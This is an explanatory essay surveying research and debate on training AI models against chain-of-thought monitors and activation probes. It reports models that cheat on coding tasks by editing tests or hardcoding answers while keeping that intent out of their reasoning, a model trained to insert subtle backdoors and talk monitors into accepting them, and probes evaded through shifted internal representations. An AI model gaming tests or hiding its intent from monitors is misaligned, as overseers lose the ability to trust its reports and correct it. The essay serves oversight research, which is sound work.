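In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model at OpenAI to repair small codebases until all their tests passed. The model could edit the tests, though its instructions prohibited this. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. GPT-4o monitored the model's written reasoning but didn't see its actions.

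When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model learned to cheat, and by halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case. In a second run, the model also had to avoid triggering the monitor to earn its reward. It cheated less and produced more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

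Josh Levy objected that this design made hiding the easiest option, because the model could cheat openly in its actions as long as it kept its intent out of its reasoning. Baker and colleagues agree that such simple hacks could go undetected only because the monitor wasn't given the model's actions. A monitor given both the reasoning and the actions might have made it easier for the model to solve the problem honestly.

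An experiment at Anthropic gives Levy's objection some support. Researchers trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to insert subtle backdoors into code without a monitor noticing. The model used its reasoning to devise more sophisticated backdoors when the monitor saw only the finished code, and to persuade the monitor that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. When both monitors were used at once, the model couldn't use its reasoning to insert more backdoors without alerting the one that read the reasoning. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, and a newer model might succeed.

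Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, offer a way to predict when such training will make reasoning less informative. They split the reward into a term for the output and a term for the reasoning. The terms conflict when the output term rewards something that the reasoning term penalises the model for thinking about. In their experiments, training with conflicting terms made the reasoning harder to monitor, though such rewards were also difficult to optimise. They predict that training will not affect monitorability if the terms are unrelated, and will improve it if the terms support each other.

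The OpenAI experiment is a clear case of conflict, because cheating passed the tests but the model lost its reward if it reasoned about cheating. Simply rewarding clear writing may be close to the unrelated case, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively suggests. The framework implies that the same penalty could be harmless in one task and harmful in another, depending on whether misbehaviour earns reward. But developers often use a monitor because nobody knows where misbehaviour earns reward.

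### Pressure that nobody intended

Mowshowitz's rule is harder to follow because training on outputs can also change the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, reports that this can happen even when the monitor never sees the reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise this to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces the reasoning that preceded it. The researchers tested a remedy for each effect, and together they improved the balance between monitorability and task performance.

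Developers can also exert pressure through which bugs they choose to fix. OpenAI used its monitor to find bugs in its training environments that let models cheat. Baker and colleagues point out that if engineers fix only the bugs the monitor flags, any cheating that survives will be the kind the monitor misses, though they hadn't seen this happen. Mowshowitz, the rule's strongest advocate, agrees that any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model applies some pressure, so even for him the rule is a matter of degree.

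Companies have also broken the rule by accident. Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward signal in about 8 percent of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same technical error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed less than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training.

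Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that auditing 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 percent of samples were affected, the chance of missing them all would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same audit would have had at most a 1 percent chance of finding the smaller error.

Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, but OpenAI then found that it had made the same one. For example, a grader that could see the model's reasoning scored 1.5 percent of the responses in the affected part of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. OpenAI found no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant.

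Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that serious damage is unlikely, but puts the chance that the models learned not to mention something worrying, such as a desire for power, at about 3 percent. Suppose a model mentioned such a desire in 0.1 percent of the affected responses, and the grader penalized it each time. That would be only 15 in every million responses overall, too few to change the average scores, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the desire. (The review gives the figure as 150 in a million, which doesn't match its percentages.)

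OpenAI also deliberately rewarded or penalised various properties of written reasoning. All but one of these experiments did this to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model, and the reasoning didn't change substantially. This is good evidence about the properties OpenAI tested, but training could suppress rare admissions faster or slower.

### From text to activations

None of this directly shows what happens when developers train on activations. If a developer uses a probe's score as an ordinary reward, training only selects among texts, as it does with a penalty on written reasoning. But a developer can also pass gradients through the probe.

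Written reasoning and activations also differ in how easily a developer can replace a broken monitor. If a probe on activations fails, the developer can train a new one on another layer, but no monitor of written reasoning can find an incriminating thought that never appears in it. Written reasoning is easier to read, though. Baker and colleagues note that a word such as "elephant" means much the same in any model's reasoning, so one language model can monitor another without special training. Activations differ from model to model, and people can't read them unaided.

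Evidence from probes suggests that part of the objection applies here too. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by hardcoding the expected answers, and penalised responses that a deception probe flagged. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts that some models evaded the probe by justifying the hack in their responses. With a large enough probe penalty and KL penalty, the models became honest.

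Other models evaded the probes because their internal representations changed, which happened even when training included no probe penalty. In one experiment, general deception probes had about a 0.99 probability of ranking a deceptive response above an honest one before training. Afterward, that probability fell to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is random guessing. A new probe trained on the coding task still detected the hack perfectly. Leaving a probe out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep working.

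Rewards can also make activations harder to read even when no gradient passes through the probe. Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for writing harmful text that a probe missed. When they ran the same text through the original and trained models, about 30 percent of the evasion remained, so that share must have come from changed activations. Because the task rewarded harmful text and offered no honest alternative, it was a harsher test than most training.

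Using the KL penalty to safeguard written reasoning may instead make that reasoning less faithful. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained two models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. The one trained with a KL penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match what it did, while the other's reasoning was faithful. The penalty may have caused this by keeping the reasoning close to what the original model would have written, which would seldom have included plans to cheat. However, this is only one pair of runs.

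The evidence from text supports the prediction that reward can select for behaviour a detector misses. It is much weaker evidence about whether activations become unreadable, which depends on how the probe is used in training and what else the task rewards.

### Every training signal is a proxy

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, opposes a blanket ban on using internals in training. All training rewards a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the developer wants. By convention, developers may train on a model's behaviour but not on its written reasoning, and they mostly don't bother with its internals. Nanda sees no reason in principle for this division and thinks only experiments can show which proxies are safe.

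A model's internals might also provide information that its behaviour doesn't. Suppose two models refuse to cheat on a test, one because it follows its instructions and the other because it has noticed someone is watching. A reward based on their actions would be the same for both. If a probe could reliably detect the second model's motive, a developer could reward only the first.

Nanda also doubts that developers would give up much, since no current lie detector seems trustworthy and companies have only begun to use interpretability when auditing their models. The DolusChat results support this doubt, because the detectors caught fewer than a tenth of the lies models told without being instructed to. But a detector that misses so many lies would also be a poor source of rewards.

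Nanda defends research, not immediate use in the largest models, and expected inconvenient engineering to prevent such use for some time. Commenters disagreed, and one estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most. In July 2026 Goodfire, which ran the hallucination experiment, announced a private beta of Silico, a training platform on which it had reproduced its method of rewarding models with probes. Inconvenience seems unlikely to prevent this kind of training for long, at least at smaller developers.

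One comment points out that reward models, which are already in use, are much like probes. A typical reward model applies a linear layer to a language model's final activations to produce a score. This is a good reason not to treat every score computed from activations as dangerous. However, a reward model normally reads the activations of a separate network, so the comparison fits probes on a frozen copy better than probes on the model in training.

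### What a held-out detector has to do

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes at length a reply from Bronson Schoen, who rejects the suggestion that critics hold internals to an unfair standard. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning that came before it, and then the activations that produced the reasoning, but one who trains on activations has nothing earlier to check. If the bad behaviour then disappears, the obvious worry is that the activations have become misleading.

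Schoen also objects that, in practice, companies will tend to assume a useful technique doesn't cause obfuscation unless someone has already shown that it does. Schoen thinks the burden of proof should be reversed, and would want a detector that the developer has good reason to believe training hasn't compromised.

Nanda replied that "internals" covers many possible detectors. If training defeats a linear probe, other detectors might still work, such as a nonlinear probe, a probe for another concept, or an activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about activations). Nanda thinks it would be easy to show that a technique causes obfuscation, but that to argue against it, critics would also have to show that it fails at its purpose or breaks a tool that matters.

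Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, takes a middle position. He would let developers train on some measures of alignment if they keep others, and anything remotely similar to them, out of training. Excluding similar measures is a stricter requirement than it sounds, because detectors that look different can miss the same things.

Suppose two detectors each miss 10 percent of deceptive responses, and a developer trains against one until the only deceptive responses the model still writes are ones that detector misses. The other detector will still catch 90 percent of these if the two detectors' misses are independent, but none if they miss exactly the same responses. Both detectors had a true positive rate of 90 percent before training, so the developer couldn't have used that figure alone to tell which would happen.

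In Goodfire's work, a new linear probe could still detect a property after training had made the original probe much less accurate. But in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, general deception probes stopped working on a task even though training hadn't used them. Schoen is right to demand a detector kept out of training, and Nanda is also right that one detector can fail without the others failing. Developers need to measure how far the detectors fail together, which requires known examples of deception from the trained model.

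### Probes retrained during training

One of the methods that worries Nanda most is retraining a probe every hundred steps or so, which would keep it accurate as the model changes. If the probe is frozen, training can move information from one direction in the model's activations to another, where the frozen probe misses it but a new probe could find it after training. If the developer keeps retraining the probe, each such move evades it only briefly, so training may eventually favour representations that no probe of that kind can read.

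For example, suppose a model represents a lie by giving two activations the same sign, either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a true statement by giving them opposite signs, either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If all four pairs are equally common, each activation averages zero for both lies and true statements, and no straight line can separate lies from true statements. A linear probe would fail however often the developer retrained it, but a probe that multiplied the two activations would separate lies from true statements perfectly.

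A commenter replied that a model that has repeatedly moved the information to another direction might keep doing so, and asked why retraining the probe should lead to a less readable format. Nanda answered that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on the model to store the information in a form a probe can't read at all. That seems plausible, because moving to a new direction evades the probe only until it is retrained, while a nonlinear format continues to evade it afterward.

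Experiments haven't confirmed the worry so far. In the earlier study that updated its probe after every step, new probes could still detect harmfulness about as well as before. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, periodic retraining had little effect on how honest the models became. Much longer training could still produce a format like the one in the example, especially if the task rewarded the model for keeping the bad behaviour.

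### Leaving training an easier route

Whether a model evades a detector depends partly on whether it has an easier way to do well on its task. Nanda argues that gradient descent usually takes the path of least resistance. If a model can do well only by defeating the developer's intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. But if the model can also do well by behaving as the developer wants, the intervention only has to make evasion harder than behaving that way.

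Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) bases its approach on the principle of not fighting gradient descent. Its example is a model that trains on arithmetic in pirate slang and learns both. Researchers can use features from a sparse autoencoder to estimate which concepts a weight update would strengthen, and could then try to keep the arithmetic and leave out the slang.

The simplest method is to delete the part of each update that points in the "pirate" direction. According to Goodfire, this fails because training on the text still rewards the model for predicting slang, and the model learns another way to represent it. Preventative steering, one of the methods that inspired Goodfire's alternatives, adds an unwanted trait's direction to the activations during training, so that training does less to build the trait into the weights. When developers remove the added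 direction afterwards, most of the trait should disappear.

A critic in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* objects that choosing which parts of an update to keep would solve the problem only if researchers could identify and interpret every part. Otherwise, the training pressure shifts to the parts they don't understand. The earlier evidence on superposition and incomplete concept labels supports this objection. But the objection is strongest when training still rewards the unwanted behaviour, because without that reward there is little pressure to shift.

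*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) considers a different way to reduce the pressure. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains might inform AI safety, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that straightforwardly training language models on interpretability tools is almost certainly a bad idea, but he thinks human brains do something similar without the same problem. People can feel bad when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to beliefs as well as to direct sensations.

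According to Byrnes, this works because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, changing beliefs when predictions fail and desires in response to reward. Someone may dislike the thought of a friend's suffering, but the dislike doesn't directly change the belief that the friend is suffering. An AI system built this way could receive rewards based on its beliefs without those rewards directly distorting them.

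Shortly after publishing the post, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, one that triggers a detector and one that doesn't. If it happens to try the second, reward will make it more likely to use that plan again. The separation stops reward from directly creating a new hidden representation, but not from selecting one that already exists. Something similar happened with language models when no gradient passed through the detector.

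The separation is hard to achieve in language models because the same weights store what a model knows and shape what it does. One commenter suggests building the two parts with gradient routing, which restricts each kind of training update to chosen weights. The commenter acknowledges that nobody knows whether language models contain weights responsible for desires alone, or whether developers could create them without losing performance.

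### Discarding models instead of training them

A developer can also benefit from a detector without using it in training, by testing finished models and discarding those that fail. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott uses a simple example to argue that this differs in kind from training against the detector.

A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended, but only 10 percent of the resulting models are aligned. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones. The test is also easy to fool: small changes to the weights would let any misaligned model pass without becoming aligned. For 1,000 candidate models, the results would be:

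| Models | Aligned | Misaligned | Share aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Those that pass, with failures discarded | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Those that pass after training against the test | 100 | 900 | 10% |

In the last row, training has made every failing model pass with the smallest change that works. MacDermott compares this to someone who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. If she stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed will probably speak French. But if she announces the prize and the sentence in advance, people who don't speak French will look up the translation.

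The 50 percent figure follows mathematically from the assumptions, but the 10 percent figure doesn't. MacDermott acknowledges that adding the test to the loss could change the course of training in ways that are hard to predict. In the lie detector experiments, a sufficiently accurate detector helped make models more honest, so the pessimistic result isn't inevitable.

The OpenAI study contains a rough parallel, though Baker and colleagues discarded individual solutions rather than whole models. They let the model trained without the monitor produce up to 32 solutions to each problem, and took the first that the monitor accepted. The share of these accepted solutions that cheated stayed low throughout training. For the model trained against the monitor, the cheating rate rose quickly after about a quarter of training. Before that point, this model had produced more genuine solutions than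 the first approach with no more cheating, so a small amount of training against the monitor was better than discarding alone.

Discarding failures can require many attempts. By the middle of training, the first model often failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32 attempts. In MacDermott's example, only 180 of the 1,000 models pass, so a developer would need between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, considers runs that cost $10 billion each, which would put the average total at about $56 billion. A developer who could afford only three runs would have a 55 percent chance of getting no model that passed.

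The example also assumes that each training idea succeeds or fails independently. One commenter thinks alignment is more likely to be either easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In an extreme version, there is a 10 percent chance that every idea works and a 90 percent chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt would then have a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If one model fails before another passes, the chance that the second is aligned falls to 10 percent, and after two failures it is about 1 percent. A developer who kept trying until something passed would get an aligned model 10 percent of the time, the same rate as without the test.

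The outcome also depends on how many models would be aligned before testing. In terms of odds, the ratio of aligned to misaligned models,

odds after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned start at 1 to 9. Aligned models pass the test 9 times as often as misaligned ones, so the odds for a model that passes are 1 to 1. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that training on the test could make the test less accurate but improve the starting odds by enough to outweigh the lost accuracy. Suppose training raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 30 percent and lowered the ratio of pass rates from 9 to 3. The odds after testing would be 3/7 × 3, or 9 to 7, so 56 percent of the models that passed would be aligned.

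This could happen if training on the test early on guided a model towards good values before it became capable of faking them. There is no evidence yet that this would work in practice, but the calculation shows that discarding failures isn't always better. The benefit of discarding also depends on how good the test is to begin with. MacDermott concedes that if only 1 percent of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, discarding failures raises the aligned share to just 2 percent.

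Even a test that is never used in training can become easier to fool as models grow more capable. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a sufficiently smart deceptive model can leave its deception out of its written reasoning. Developers also normally use test results to decide what to try next, so the test still has some indirect influence on training. MacDermott notes that overfitting to a test in this way is usually a much smaller problem than overfitting from training on it directly.

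### Safeguards that both sides could accept

The least controversial step is to run these experiments on models that nobody will deploy. Mowshowitz called the OpenAI paper excellent, even though its central experiment broke his rule. The experiment used a non-frontier model, and the researchers could measure cheating without relying on the monitor. Nanda wants more work of this kind, and Schoen objects that companies might adopt a technique before anyone has done such work.

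For models they plan to deploy, developers could choose held-out detectors before training begins and record which signals training may use. Goodfire itself proposes using one set of interpretability techniques to train and another to test. To satisfy Schoen and Kokotajlo, the second set would have to differ in substance from the first, for example by reading other layers, learning from other data or not using probes at all. After training, developers would check that the held-out detectors still catch known examples of the bad behaviour.

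If a held-out detector then finds a problem, the developer should go back to an earlier version of the model or start again, rather than train until the detector stops responding. Each new attempt makes the detector a little less independent, so a model that passes on the first attempt deserves more trust than one that passes on the tenth.

Developers who put a probe in the reward could freeze the probe and block gradients through it, which would meet some of Nanda's and Byrnes's concerns. Mowshowitz's rule would still forbid using the probe. Both sides should welcome automatic checks for accidental exposure of a model's reasoning to graders. OpenAI built a system to find training runs where this happened, and Redwood suggests altering the reasoning in a sample of responses to see whether the reward changes. OpenAI also showed Redwood a draft of its findings and added information the reviewers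 requested.

*Don't you mean "the most conditionally forbidden technique"?* proposes the stricter condition that developers do no further capabilities training on a model once they have used interpretability tools to train it. Otherwise, the later training could reinforce any bad behaviour the tools had missed. The condition would allow a final round of honesty training with these tools, but would rule out using a probe to penalise reward hacking while a model is still learning to code.
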